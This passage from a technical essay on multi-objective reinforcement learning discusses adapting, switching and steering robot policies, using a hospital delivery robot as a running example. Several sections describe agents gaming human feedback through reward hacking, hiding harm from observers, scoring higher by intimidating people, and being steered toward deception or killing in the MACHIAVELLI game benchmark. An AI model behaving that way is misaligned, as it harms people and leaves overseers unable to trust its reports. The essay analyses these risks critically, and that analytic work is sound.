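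One shift can also cause the other. If a patient breaks a hip after a collision, the staff may start to put far more weight on harm. They may also step aside out of fear whenever the robot approaches, which lowers the number of bumps. Asking the staff about the old figures would reveal their new preference, and counting bumps per encounter would show that the robot now meets fewer people at close range. It would be harder to tell whether the floor is still dangerous, because the people who used to be in the way have moved. A braking test in an empty corridor would settle that without putting anyone in the robot's path.

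## Switching to another trained policy

When only people's preferences have changed, the operator can ask the staff and choose another policy from the stored table. But a ward has many users, and few of them think of their preferences as numerical weights. In Harland and colleagues' adaptive alignment proposal, the robot itself detects users' displeasure and chooses another policy.

### How the loop works

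The agent has a set of trained policies, each best for some balance of the objectives. For a new user, it runs a default policy, perhaps adjusted to what it can tell about the person. For example, a voice assistant might assume that someone who asks a question aloud wants a short answer. For a returning user, it starts from what it learned about them last time.

After each interaction, the agent observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sigh. It interprets the reaction based on what just happened, what people usually want in that situation, and its history with this user. If the reaction doesn't match its estimate of the user's preferences, the agent updates the estimate and switches to another trained policy, without changing the policies themselves.

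Harland and colleagues expect this to require less effort from users than explicit feedback. The agent can keep a profile for each person and use the average profile to improve its default. Its updates may also reveal objectives that nobody included. Harland and colleagues proposed all of this at a workshop in 2024 and reported no experiment.

### Turning a reaction into new weights

The hardest step is working out which objective a reaction is about. Harland and colleagues give an example of an update rule. For each objective i,

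$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat{\zeta}\,\left(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}\right) - \tau_i$$

Here Δᵢ is the change in the objective's importance, and ζ̂ is the user's reaction, rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The bracket compares the score the agent just achieved with an ideal score. The factor αᵢ sets how strongly reactions affect this objective, and τᵢ is an activation threshold. If displeasure counts as negative, multiplying it by a shortfall gives a positive number, so the objective gains weight.

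Suppose a nurse complains about a bump on an ordinary day with policy B, which makes 8 deliveries an hour and has one bump a day. If the ideal is 10 deliveries and no bumps, the shortfalls are 2 and 1. With a reaction of −1, and an α of 0.1 and a τ of 0.05 for both objectives, the speed weight increases by 0.15 and the harm weight by 0.05. If the weights were equal before the complaint, the speed weight is 0.54 after they are rescaled to sum to one. After two more such complaints, the speed weight passes 0.6 and the robot loads policy A, which has four bumps a day instead of one.

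A larger α for harm would fix this case. But if the nurse had complained about slow deliveries on the same day, the robot would have become more careful and even slower. The reaction is a single number, so the equation can't distinguish two complaints that follow the same scores. The agent needs other evidence, such as whether the nurse frowned just after a bump. Harland and colleagues allow for such context and suggest that the agent could learn by trial and error which update suits each context, although some of those trials would be wrong updates made on real users.

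Taken literally, the equation subtracts the threshold τ from every weight even when nobody reacts. Rescaling then gives the objective with more weight a slightly larger share, so a speed weight of 0.54 would slowly rise on days without reactions. To avoid this, a programmer would have to ignore changes smaller than τ.

### Jumping to the best policy or moving in small steps

If the agent knows each policy's value vector, it can score every policy under the new preferences and switch to the best one. Otherwise, Harland and colleagues suggest moving along the Pareto front to the next policy, or mixture of policies, in the direction of the update. This requires fewer comparisons and may seem more stable to the user, but large changes take longer.

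From slowest to fastest, the hospital's policies are C, D, B and A. If A injures a patient, jumping straight to C stops the bumps at once, while moving one policy at a time means going through B and D and may need a new complaint at each step. But if the robot is running C and misreads a frown, a jump could load A, which causes four bumps a day, while a single step would load D, which causes 0.9. The robot could therefore jump to slower policies but move to faster ones one step at a time. Moving from D to B adds only 0.1 bumps a day, but moving from B to A adds 3, so a limit on step size should be stated in bumps.

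*Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (2017) presents algorithms for policies that change over time to produce a desired trade-off. One of them lets a person move the target point on a plot of the Pareto front while the agent is learning, so the person's preference doesn't have to be inferred from facial expressions.

Small changes in weight are less predictable when one network takes the weights as an input, because they may not change behaviour in the intended direction. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that expected utility, like hypervolume, can miss this. It takes the best result in the whole set for each weight, whether or not the agent produces that result when given that weight. They propose measuring how well the order of the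 results matches the order of the weights. Suppose an operator tries harm weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and gets 4, 1, 2 and 0 bumps a day. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so Kendall's rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. Because of the reversed pair, an operator who responds to a complaint by raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would double the number of bumps.

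Automatic small steps have worked on a real robot. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had a four-legged robot carry loose, stacked boxes over slopes and steps on a board without edges. They trained one policy that takes weights for movement and for keeping the boxes stable, then froze it. Next they trained a second network, the weight adjuster, to choose the weights from the robot's sense of its own posture and motion. The adjuster changes the weights less often than the policy moves the legs, and its training penalises sudden changes:

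$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \lambda_t \left\lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_{t-1} \right\rVert^2$$

Here w is the pair of weights, and λ ranges from 0.02 to 0.5. The value of λ is high when the robot is stable and low when its posture or commands change quickly, because a low λ lets the weights change faster. Across eight real-world tasks, the robot succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% with a policy trained on one fixed combination of rewards. In simulation, it also did well with three boxes after training with only two.

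Only one of the two robots had an adjuster, but they were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the adjuster helped. The adjuster's task was also easier than that of one that has to interpret users' reactions. Its goal never changed, and a simulator could measure exactly how far each box had slipped, while nobody can simulate a nurse's displeasure that accurately.

### An apologetic robot in a living room

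Harland, Dazeley and colleagues tested a simple version of the general loop in *AI apology* (2023), before they proposed the loop itself. They used a simulated robot in a living room laid out as a grid. The robot has to collect some rubbish and return home. It gets 50 points for finishing and loses one for each step. Two separate objectives each carry a 50-point penalty, one for leaving a table out of place and the other for running over the cat's tail. The robot can cancel the table penalty by moving the table back.

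The researchers used two layouts. In Environment A, an easy route spares the cat but displaces the table, and a harder route of at least 15 steps spares the table but not the cat. In Environment B, the easy route spares the table and the harder one spares the cat. The robot can't finish the task in either layout without disturbing the cat or the table.

The robot chose its actions by thresholded ordering, with a threshold for each of the three objectives. Each threshold was either on, at a demanding value, or off, at a value so low that any result would pass, which gave eight settings. The robot trained for 4,000 episodes while cycling through these settings, and the researchers repeated the training in ten independent trials. They then froze what the robot had learned. From each starting setting, they ran ten episodes without apologies, ten with apologies, and ten without.

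Each simulated user objected to the robot displacing the table, running over the cat's tail, both or neither. The robot could always tell whether a user was upset, and nothing outside the task ever upset them. If a user became upset just as the robot did one of these things, the robot took that to be the cause. It apologised using a template and changed its thresholds to protect the corresponding objective from then on. With later apologies, it could add priorities but not remove earlier ones. If it harmed something it was already protecting, it apologised again and admitted that it couldn't do better.

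This table shows how much the share of runs that met each objective changed after the apologies, averaged over the eight starting settings. A change of 1 would mean the share rose from no runs to all of them.

| Environment | What the user minded | Task finished | Table in place | Cat undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Table | −0.44 | +0.51 | −0.14 |
| A | Cat | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| A | Both | −0.46 | +0.60 | −0.14 |
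| B | Table | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| B | Cat | −0.09 | −0.84 | +0.85 |
| B | Both | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.14 |

For users who cared about only one objective, that objective improved significantly in both layouts. The gains were small where the easy route already protected it, and the large gains came with large losses on other objectives. In Environment A, protecting the table reduced the share of finished tasks by 0.7 when starting from four of the eight settings, and by 0.6 from a fifth setting. In some runs, the robot avoided the table by repeating a useless action for 1,000 steps.

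In Environment B, the robot usually displaced the table when it protected the cat. For six starting settings, switching to protect the cat cut the share of runs with the table in place from 100% to 0%. For a seventh, the share fell by 70 percentage points. The robot still finished most runs, but often inefficiently. When it protected only the cat, its average task score was −184, compared with 47 at most other settings.

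In Environment B, the user who minded both the table being disturbed and the cat's tail being run over fared worst. The robot kept to the easy route, leaving the table undisturbed but repeatedly running over the cat's tail. It apologised in every episode of the apology stage, 800 times in all. Its apologies identified the problem with 99% accuracy, but the robot still couldn't avoid the tail.

The robot never learned the harder route in either layout in any of the ten trials. Once it had found an easy route that was good enough, it didn't explore far from it. In Environment A, the harder route would have let it finish the task and spare the table, but changing the thresholds couldn't select behaviour it had never learned. Even the harder route wouldn't have been enough for the user who minded both. The robot would have had to abandon the task, and in Environment B it hadn't learned to do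 that at the setting that protects both.

Harland and colleagues consider it desirable to abandon the task when the harm would be serious. This makes sense for a robot that collects rubbish, but it is less clearly right for one that carries medicine, because patients can also be harmed if it stops.

Vamplew and colleagues cite this agent as an example of adapting to new preferences without retraining. If the set lacks a suitable policy, someone has to add one. Yang and colleagues tested doing this with a short round of extra training. They left 30% of the range of preferences out of their large policy's training data, then trained it for 1,000 more steps on examples of good trade-offs from the missing range. On all six tasks, the policy had a higher hypervolume in that range than a model trained from scratch. But this method requires recordings of good behaviour for the missing preferences,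 which the living-room robot never produced.

### Inferring preferences and limits from demonstrations

Many methods for adapting to new preferences assume that someone has already stated them. In *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2024) trained one policy to follow preferences that change during a run, for example between regions of a map, but the agent receives each new preference as an input. *Conciliator Steering* requires less from the user, who only has to rank the objectives by priority.

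The user can also show the agent what to do. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called PDOA (Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation). It first trains policies for many different weights on recorded data. After deployment, it uses a few demonstrations to estimate which weights the demonstrator had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

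$$P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{B}) \ \propto\ P(\mathbf{w}) \prod_i P_{\mathbf{w}}(s_i)\ \pi_{\mathbf{w}}(a_i \mid s_i)\ P_{\mathbf{w}}(s_i', \mathbf{r}_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Here B is the set of demonstrated steps, each with a state s, an action a, a next state s′ and rewards r. The weights w are likely if they were common in the training data and the policy for w would probably have reached the same states, taken the same actions and had the same results. The probabilities of the states and results are hard to calculate, so Lin and colleagues replace them with a measure of how well the forecasts for w match the demonstrated rewards. They then fit a normal distribution to the plausible weights, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each objective.

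The same method can handle a limit on harm that nobody has stated. Instead of estimating the limit, it treats harm as another objective and estimates its weight. This relies on a theorem that a problem with a limit on average harm has an equivalent problem without one, in which harm has a suitable price. If the method underestimates this price, the robot may exceed the limit, so it raises the estimated weight:

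$$b = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)}{\alpha}$$

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The result, b, is the average of the highest α share of the plausible weights. In the safety tests α was 0.7, which adds about half a standard deviation. A harm weight estimated at 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, becomes 0.35 before the weights are rescaled. More demonstrations narrow the distribution and so reduce this extra caution.

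Lin and colleagues tested PDOA on simulated robots. On tasks without limits, PDOA inferred weights close to the true ones, and the resulting policies performed about as well as those of agents that knew the true weights. In eight safety tasks, where balls, cars, drones and ants had to avoid risky areas, the better of two versions of PDOA stayed within most of the hidden limits and got a similar reward to a method that knew them. That version also came close to the best available results on four tasks that combined two objectives with a speed limit. By default, PDOA used 128 demonstrated steps from two runs, but 16 steps still gave fairly safe results.

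The robots still broke some of the limits, though greater caution reduced the violations and eliminated them in some tests. The other version of PDOA, which uses a different underlying algorithm, did poorly on the safety tasks, where the recorded data contained many bad runs. For the demonstrations, the researchers picked the highest-scoring runs that met each limit. They acknowledge that assembling demonstrations may take expertise, and that the calculations may be too slow for systems that must respond quickly.

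Replacing a limit with a weighted penalty also causes problems that the tests don't cover. Since no weights select D, a hospital that wants at most 0.95 bumps a day would get either B, which slightly exceeds the limit, or C, which is slower than necessary. The theorem avoids this only by mixing policies, which doesn't keep every day within the limit. The right weight also depends on the environment. A weight inferred from dry-floor demonstrations may select B, which meets a limit of 2 bumps on a dry floor but exceeds it on a wet one.

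Later work has tried to learn limits from simpler feedback. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) has people compare pairs of short recorded segments and label each segment safe or unsafe. The method learns what to pursue from the comparisons and what to avoid from the labels. This helps make disapproval less ambiguous, because a person can prefer the faster of two runs and still mark it as unsafe. However, the method trains a policy on this data instead of choosing from a stored set of policies. Adikari and colleagues note that earlier interactive methods infer weights from comparisons, demonstrations or language, but still train on known rewards for each objective, so they can't discover a missing objective.

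### When reactions mislead

The living-room robot's users never frowned for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose a nurse does so on 10% of the robot's visits, and the robot bumps into someone on 1% of visits, which always causes a frown. Then only about one frown in eleven is about a bump. The experiment's rule would filter out most of the others, because it attributes a frown to the robot's behavior only if something bad has just happened. The rule works well for distinct events like bumps but less well for speed, because a robot is nearly always slower than someone would like. If the designers count slowness as a possible cause, the robot may attribute every unexplained frown to it and keep speeding up.

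Even when the robot could read the user's mood perfectly, it sometimes had difficulty attributing that mood to the right cause. For the user who minded the cat in Environment A, the reported average accuracy was only 9%. That average is lowered by zeros for four settings in which the robot never apologised, but accuracy at the other four was still only 29% or 8%. Harland and colleagues think the low accuracy may be because the table and the cat were close together, and suggest that the robot could check its explanation by talking to the user.

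They also suggest learning from occasions when the user wasn't upset. If the robot has often displaced the table without any reaction, the table is less likely to be the cause the next time the user is upset. This could be dangerous with people who don't show displeasure. A sedated patient won't frown at a bump, so the robot would learn that bumps don't matter. Averaging everyone's profiles to set the default would then spread the mistake to new patients. The hospital should count bumps with a sensor and treat a lack of reaction as missing information.

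A robot that selects policies to avoid frowns can also succeed by causing harm where nobody sees it. According to the 2024 proposal, systems trained on human feedback are prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what people want, and self-review may hide such problems. The proposal recommends that the agent explain its updates. If the robot reported raising the speed weight because of a frown, the nurse could at least correct it.

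Even a correct reading comes too late for the person the robot has already hit. In Hayes and colleagues' scenario, the user can catch a bad choice before the policy runs, but the loop can't. Since each new user has a separate profile, the robot could end up bumping into every new patient once before it learns that bumps matter. A cautious default makes the first mistake much less harmful. If the robot starts with C and speeds up when people get impatient, that mistake is a late delivery rather than a collision.

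After causing harm, the robot can try to make amends. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) review research on what makes an apology effective. Besides explaining the cause, the offender can promise to change and offer to put things right, and then do both. After a bump, the robot could call a nurse to check on the patient and record the incident for the operator. Harland and colleagues also warn about overtrust, when people rely on a system more than they should. In the living room, for the user who minded both, a convincing promise to avoid the cat would have been false in most later episodes. The robot's repeated admission that it couldn't improve was more useful because it didn't encourage that overtrust.

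Apologies have mixed effects on trust. In one study cited in the review, an apology made a robot likeable again but did less to restore its apparent intelligence. This may be appropriate if the robot is likely to repeat the mistake.

None of these replies prevents a misread frown from loosening a safety limit, so the designers should restrict how far reactions can move the limit. For example, they could let staff reactions move the harm threshold between 0 and 2 bumps a day, changing it by at most 0.5 a week, and let only the operator raise it above 2. Misread frowns then can't make the robot load policy A, as long as the stored figures are correct. The living-room robot's rule was stricter because its apologies could only add protections. But if protections build up, the robot can end up with nothing useful to do, so someone must be able to remove them after checking the cause.

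### When people adapt to the robot

As well as stepping aside for a fast robot, people may stop watching out for a careful one. Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that react to the policy in use. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model a gradual reaction:

$$P_t = \mathcal{P}(\pi_t, P_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

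P_t gives the probabilities of what happens after each action in round t, and π_t is the policy in use. P_{t−1} and r_{t−1} are the probabilities and rewards from the previous round, because people don't lose their old habits at once. A similar equation describes how the rewards change. A policy π is performatively stable if it is the best choice once everyone has adapted to it:

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$$

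where the right-hand side compares the values of all policies π′ in the conditions that π eventually creates.

Suppose the hospital chooses only between A and C, with equal weights. After a month of C, people ignore the robot, so A would have 8 bumps a day and score 1, while C scores 2.5. After a month of A, people keep out of the way, so A has one bump a day and scores 4.5, while C would still score 2.5. A robot that picks the best policy for current conditions will therefore keep whichever it started with.

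*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for settling on stable policies that may not be optimal. It seeks the policy with the highest score after the environment has reacted, which in this example is A. But A scores well only because people have learned to avoid it, and neither objective accounts for a frail patient who no longer dares to walk down the corridor. An agent that accounts for people's reactions can score higher by intimidating them, unless the designers measure or forbid this.

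The timing of each change also matters. Rank and colleagues compare three schedules for retraining a policy. The first retrains after every round. The second keeps the same policy for several rounds so that the environment can settle, then retrains on data from the last round. Their own method also waits, but it retrains on data from all of these rounds, with more from the recent ones. They prove that all three approach a stable policy if the environment reacts weakly enough and training includes a strong enough penalty on concentrating on a few states and actions. They tested the schedules in a simulated grid where one agent proposed moves and another gradually changed how it overrode them. Their method settled fastest, even though it retrained less often than the first schedule.

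These proofs concern retraining, but the reason for waiting also applies to switching. If the hospital judges A on its first day, it measures how people respond to a fast robot when they are used to a slow one. It would learn more by keeping a new policy for a week or two before using people's reactions to decide whether to switch again, with an exception for any policy that exceeds the harm limit.

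Waiting doesn't help if no single policy is stable. For example, a fast robot might make patients so nervous that they freeze in front of it, which makes C the better choice. A few weeks of C might then calm them down until A looks better again, and the robot would switch back and forth indefinitely. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that mixtures of policies can achieve a form of stability without assuming that the environment reacts weakly. In the hospital, a mixture might run A on some days and C on others. This would end the cycle, but the robot could still exceed the bump limit on A days.

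## Steering a policy that cannot be retrained

Switching works only if someone has already trained a suitable policy. Suppose the hospital owns a single policy and can't retrain it, because the supplier has deleted the training data or because an inspector approved those exact parameters. The operator can still steer the robot with a program that, in each state, combines the frozen policy's action probabilities with those of a second model and chooses an action from the result. The frozen policy, unlike the planners that TORA blends, wasn't trained to be combined with other models.

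### Adding and multiplying probabilities

Suppose the robot can push past a patient or wait. The frozen policy gives pushing past a probability of 0.7, and a safety model gives it 0.02. An equal mixture of the two gives it 0.36. Even if the safety model gave it zero, the mixture would still give it 0.35, because an equal mixture always keeps at least half of the probability that the frozen policy gives an action.

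The alternative is to multiply the probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, \rho(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a' \mid s)^{\alpha}\, \rho(a' \mid s)^{1-\alpha}}$$

Here π₀ is the frozen policy, ρ is the steering model, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the frozen policy. With α at 0.5, pushing past gets √(0.7 × 0.02), or about 0.12, and waiting gets √(0.3 × 0.98), or about 0.54. Dividing each by their sum gives pushing past a probability of 0.18, half of what the mixture gives it.

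Multiplication also lets the frozen policy rule out actions. If it gives a forbidden action a probability of zero, the product is zero for any α above zero. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a finite set of actions. An equal mixture would instead choose that action 30% of the time if the steering model gave it a probability of 0.6. The steering model can also rule out actions, as long as α is below one. If the two together rule out every action, the formula divides by zero, and the robot needs a fallback such as stopping.

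But the veto requires a probability of exactly zero, which most networks never produce. They usually turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every action a probability above zero. If the frozen policy gives driving down the stairs a probability of 0.001 and a faulty steering model gives it 0.9, the equal product gives it about 0.09. That is far lower than the mixture's 0.45, but nearly 90 times the frozen policy's probability. A hospital that wants to forbid the stairs should therefore apply its mask after the steering.

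### Multiplying two bell curves

A robot's actions are often continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle. Its policy then usually outputs a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. For a single action dimension, the logarithm of the product is

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(a) = -\alpha\,\frac{(a-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{(a-\mu_\rho)^2}{2\sigma_\rho^2} + \text{constant}$$

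This is quadratic in a, so the product is another Gaussian. Comparing the terms in a² and in a gives its variance and mean:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\sigma_\rho^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\alpha\,\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\mu_\rho}{\sigma_\rho^2}\right)$$

Precision is one divided by the variance. The new mean is an average of the old ones, with more weight on the model with the higher precision. Suppose the frozen policy's speed has a mean of 1 metre a second and a variance of 0.04, and the steering model's has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. The precisions are 25 and 4. With both exponents equal to 0.5, the new mean is (12.5 × 1 + 2 × 2)/14.5, or about 1.14, compared with 1.5 for a plain average.

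The veto is lost because a Gaussian gives every action nonzero density. The product can even favour an action that both models avoid. If the frozen policy swerves left around a patient and an equally confident steering model swerves right, the product's mean action is to go straight ahead. A mixture of the two Gaussians would be safer here because it would swerve one way or the other.

Another common method looks for a policy that follows the steering model but pays a penalty for departing from the frozen one:

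$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[-\log \rho(a)\right] + \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's actions, which is zero when the two policies match. The solution is proportional to π₀ρ^(1/β). If β = α/(1 − α), this is the earlier product raised to the power 1/α. Raising a bell curve to a power changes its width but doesn't move its peak, so both methods give the same mean.

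Hossain and colleagues always had their robots take the mean action, which makes the two methods the same policy. They note that the algebra is standard, but that earlier work had treated the methods as distinct. In their simulations with equal exponents, the two methods scored identically in every test. An operator can therefore skip comparing them and focus on the value of α and the quality of the steering model.

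### When steering helps and when it hurts

Hossain and colleagues used four sets of recorded runs from three simulated robots, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. For each set, they trained a policy to imitate the runs and froze it. They then trained a separate steering model that takes the goal as an input, expressed as weights on forward speed, energy use and staying upright. They tested three goals on each set, one emphasising speed, one emphasising efficiency and one with equal weights, which gave 12 tests of 25 runs each.

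Each test compared the frozen policy with the best result from any way of combining the models at any setting. Steering raised the score by 55 to 144 points in four tests, made no clear difference in five, and lowered it by 291, 878 and 2,030 points in the other three. All three losses were on the speed goal, where the frozen policy was already close to its top speed and steering made the robot unstable.

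Even this mixed result overstates how well steering works in practice, because an operator has to pick a setting before seeing the scores. With equal exponents throughout, the product beat the frozen policy on the new goal in only 2 of the 12 tests, and the average score fell from 1,507 to 1,036.

One way to choose α in advance is to limit the average divergence from the frozen policy and use the strongest steering within that limit. Hossain and colleagues found that this usually came close to the best available setting. However, they judged the settings with a learned forecast of the score, which predicted better scores for strong steering even on the half-cheetah's speed goal, where simulated runs showed no clear gain.

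The case for multiplying is better when the steering model is bad. The researchers damaged it in three ways and averaged the scores over all the robots and goals. The frozen policy alone scored 1,411. (Averaging here means averaging the two means and the two spreads, not the probabilities.)

| Steering model | Used alone | Averaged with the frozen policy | Multiplied with the frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
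| Too little training | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Noise added to its parameters | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Random parameters | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

The product did best in every row, and the random model barely affected it, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to the random model's low precision. But the noisy model still cut the score by more than half. The formula weights a model by its confidence, whether or not the model is right, so the product protects well against a vague steering model but poorly against one that is confidently wrong. If the steering model in the speed example had a variance of 0.0025 instead of 0.25, the robot would go at 1.94 metres a second, however dangerous that was.

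The quality of the original policy also limits what steering can do. In two mazes, neither the frozen policy nor any steered version of it ever reached the goal. At the other extreme, the walker trained partly on expert runs scored 4,920 before steering. When it was steered towards speed, the robot kept falling over and the score dropped to between 62 and 399. With an exponent of 0.9 on the frozen policy, the score was only 78.

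Hossain and colleagues write that steering hurt all nine tests with partly expert data at every setting. Their tables show slightly better results, with steering hurting eight of the nine tests at most settings but clearly helping two hopper tests at the best setting. The tables also report the robots' ordinary reward rather than the reweighted goal, so a robot that slowed down to save energy, as instructed, could count as hurt. This doesn't explain the walker's results, because the walker was supposed to go fast.

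In all the simulator runs, the researchers changed the goal and left the physics alone. For changed physics they offer a bound. If the probabilities of what happens next shift by at most ε, the discounted return changes by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step. With γ at 0.99 and ε at just 1%, the bound is 198 times R_max, while the gap between the best and worst conceivable returns is 200 times R_max. So it promises almost nothing. On the hospital's wet floor, a steering model trained on dry-floor data would misjudge the braking distance just as the frozen policy does, and multiplying them wouldn't correct the error.

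### Steering game-playing agents away from harm

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games. In each scene the player chooses from a list of actions, and labels record which actions involve killing, deception, stealing and so on. The researchers trained an agent on each of ten games to earn as many points as possible.

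For every kind of bad behaviour, they also trained a classifier on other games. It reads the scene and a possible action and gives a score C for how likely the action is to involve that behaviour. The program turns these scores into action probabilities and mixes them with the agent's own:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\left(s_i\, C_i(a)\right), \qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0(a) + \lambda\, P(a)$$

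N is the number of behaviours to steer, and s is −1 to discourage a behaviour or +1 to encourage it. λ is the classifiers' share, so a higher λ means more steering, whereas a higher α in the product meant less steering. Because this is a sum, the classifiers can't rule out an action the agent strongly favours.

The next table gives points as a percentage of those available. The power score includes physical, economic and social influence. Power and violations are scaled so that a random player scores 100. The steered rows are averages over many agents, each steered on one behaviour at a time.

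| Agent | Points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Steered, λ = 0.2 | 19.2 | 103 | 106 |
| Steered, λ = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Steered, λ = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

The last agent, the conscience, learned with a penalty on actions that another model predicted to be harmful. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering leads to more ethical behaviour than this penalty does. Half steering does have slightly fewer violations, but it gives up 12 of the 27.7 points. At λ = 0.2, steering has as many violations as the conscience and scores 8 points lower. Retraining is clearly the better choice here if it is possible. Full steering scores no better than random play and has only slightly fewer violations in total.

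The researchers also steered agents towards bad behaviour by changing the sign of s. For the points-trained agent at λ = 0.2, this gave 108 violations and 19.3 points, almost the same as steering it away from bad behaviour. Both violation counts are far below the original 162, so most of the improvement at that setting can't come from the classifiers' ethical guidance. It is more likely that mixing in other probabilities makes the agent play worse, which reduces violations because points in these games often come from bad behaviour. An operator who measures only total harm could therefore mistake a loss of skill for successful steering.

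The classifiers control the behaviour they target. At λ = 0.8, deception fell from 142 to 71 when the researchers discouraged it and rose to 159 when they encouraged it. Killing fell from 162 to 74 when they discouraged it, but it also fell, to 144, when they encouraged it.

Steering one behaviour also affects others. Killing, physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. Deception and spying tended to rise when killing and harm fell, and vice versa, probably because the games often let the player lie instead of fight. An agent steered away from killing may therefore lie more. In the hospital, steering that reduces bumps might make the robot block doorways, so the operator should measure every objective after steering on one.

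Steering can also undo safety training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agents with a conscience towards bad behaviour at λ = 0.8, killing rose from 102 to 163 and deception from 98 to 162, at or above the levels of the agents trained only for points. The effect was much weaker for unfairness and trespassing. They present the ability to reverse training as a benefit, since someone may need to correct a badly chosen target. But anyone who can change the sign of s can also remove a learned tendency without changing the policy's parameters. The hospital should therefore restrict access to the steering settings as strictly as access to the policy itself.

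The classifiers catch about 90% of bad actions on average, but they raise many false alarms. For killing, the reported scores imply that only about one alarm in nine is correct. Mujtaba and colleagues chose this balance because they thought a missed violation was worse than excess caution. That is reasonable in a game, but a medicine robot would cause harm if eight out of nine of its stops were false alarms.

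### Adding fairness after deployment

Suppose the hospital trained its robot to maximise total deliveries, and the staff later notice that one ward gets nearly all of them. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers a frozen policy towards a fairer split. It measures fairness with the sorting formula, which gives the most weight to the worst off.

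Suppose the weights are two-thirds on the worse-served ward and one-third on the other. If the first ward has had 10 deliveries and the second has had 2, another delivery to the second raises the fairness score to 5.33, and one to the first raises it to only 5. The steering model therefore takes the running totals, R, as an input along with the current state:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, \mathbf{R}) \ \propto\ \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, Q(s, \mathbf{R}, a)\right)$$

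Q estimates how much the fairness score will rise by the end of the run if the robot takes action a and then follows the frozen policy. A smaller β means stronger steering. To learn Q, the researchers ran the frozen policy with 10% random actions and set each step's reward to the resulting change in the fairness score, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting one. As with the earlier product, an action with zero probability under the frozen policy still has zero probability after steering.

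Siddique and colleagues' stated goal doesn't quite match their training. They want the average totals to be fair, which is the SER criterion, but the step rewards they train on add up to the fairness of each run, which is the ESR criterion. For medicine, the hospital would probably want ESR anyway.

Steering was tested in three simulated tasks with three standard learning algorithms. In a wildlife task, where the agent manages endangered sea otters and the abalone they eat, steering raised the smaller population and kept the total competitive. It also produced more balanced populations than training for fairness from the start.

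In the other two tasks, the worst-off objective barely benefited. This table shows the results for one of the algorithms, PPO:

| Task | Policy | Total reward | Worst-off objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four crops | Trained for total reward | 700 | 0.01 |
| Four crops | The same policy, steered | 804 | 0.03 |
| Four crops | Trained for fairness | 483 | 52.12 |
| Three resources | Trained for total reward | 290 | 0.03 |
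| Three resources | The same policy, steered | 296 | 0.22 |
| Three resources | Trained for fairness | 280 | 57.05 |

Steering raised the total in both tasks and lowered the overall measure of inequality, because the objectives in the middle gained. The worst-off crop still got practically nothing. I suspect this is partly because Q is defined as the value of changing one action and then following the frozen policy. If a neglected crop is ten steps away, Q gives the first step towards it no value, because the frozen policy would turn back. Training for fairness didn't always prevent this either, as the worst-off crop also ended up near zero with the other two algorithms.

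The method needs separate scores at deployment. If the robot logs only total deliveries, the program can't keep a running total for each ward.

### Letting objectives bid for control

The list of objectives can change while the robot is running, as when one ward requests blood and another cancels its linen. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, give each objective its own policy, which outputs an action and a bid. The policy with the highest bid controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, and then the policies bid again. The program adds a copy of the policy when a request arrives and removes it when the request ends.

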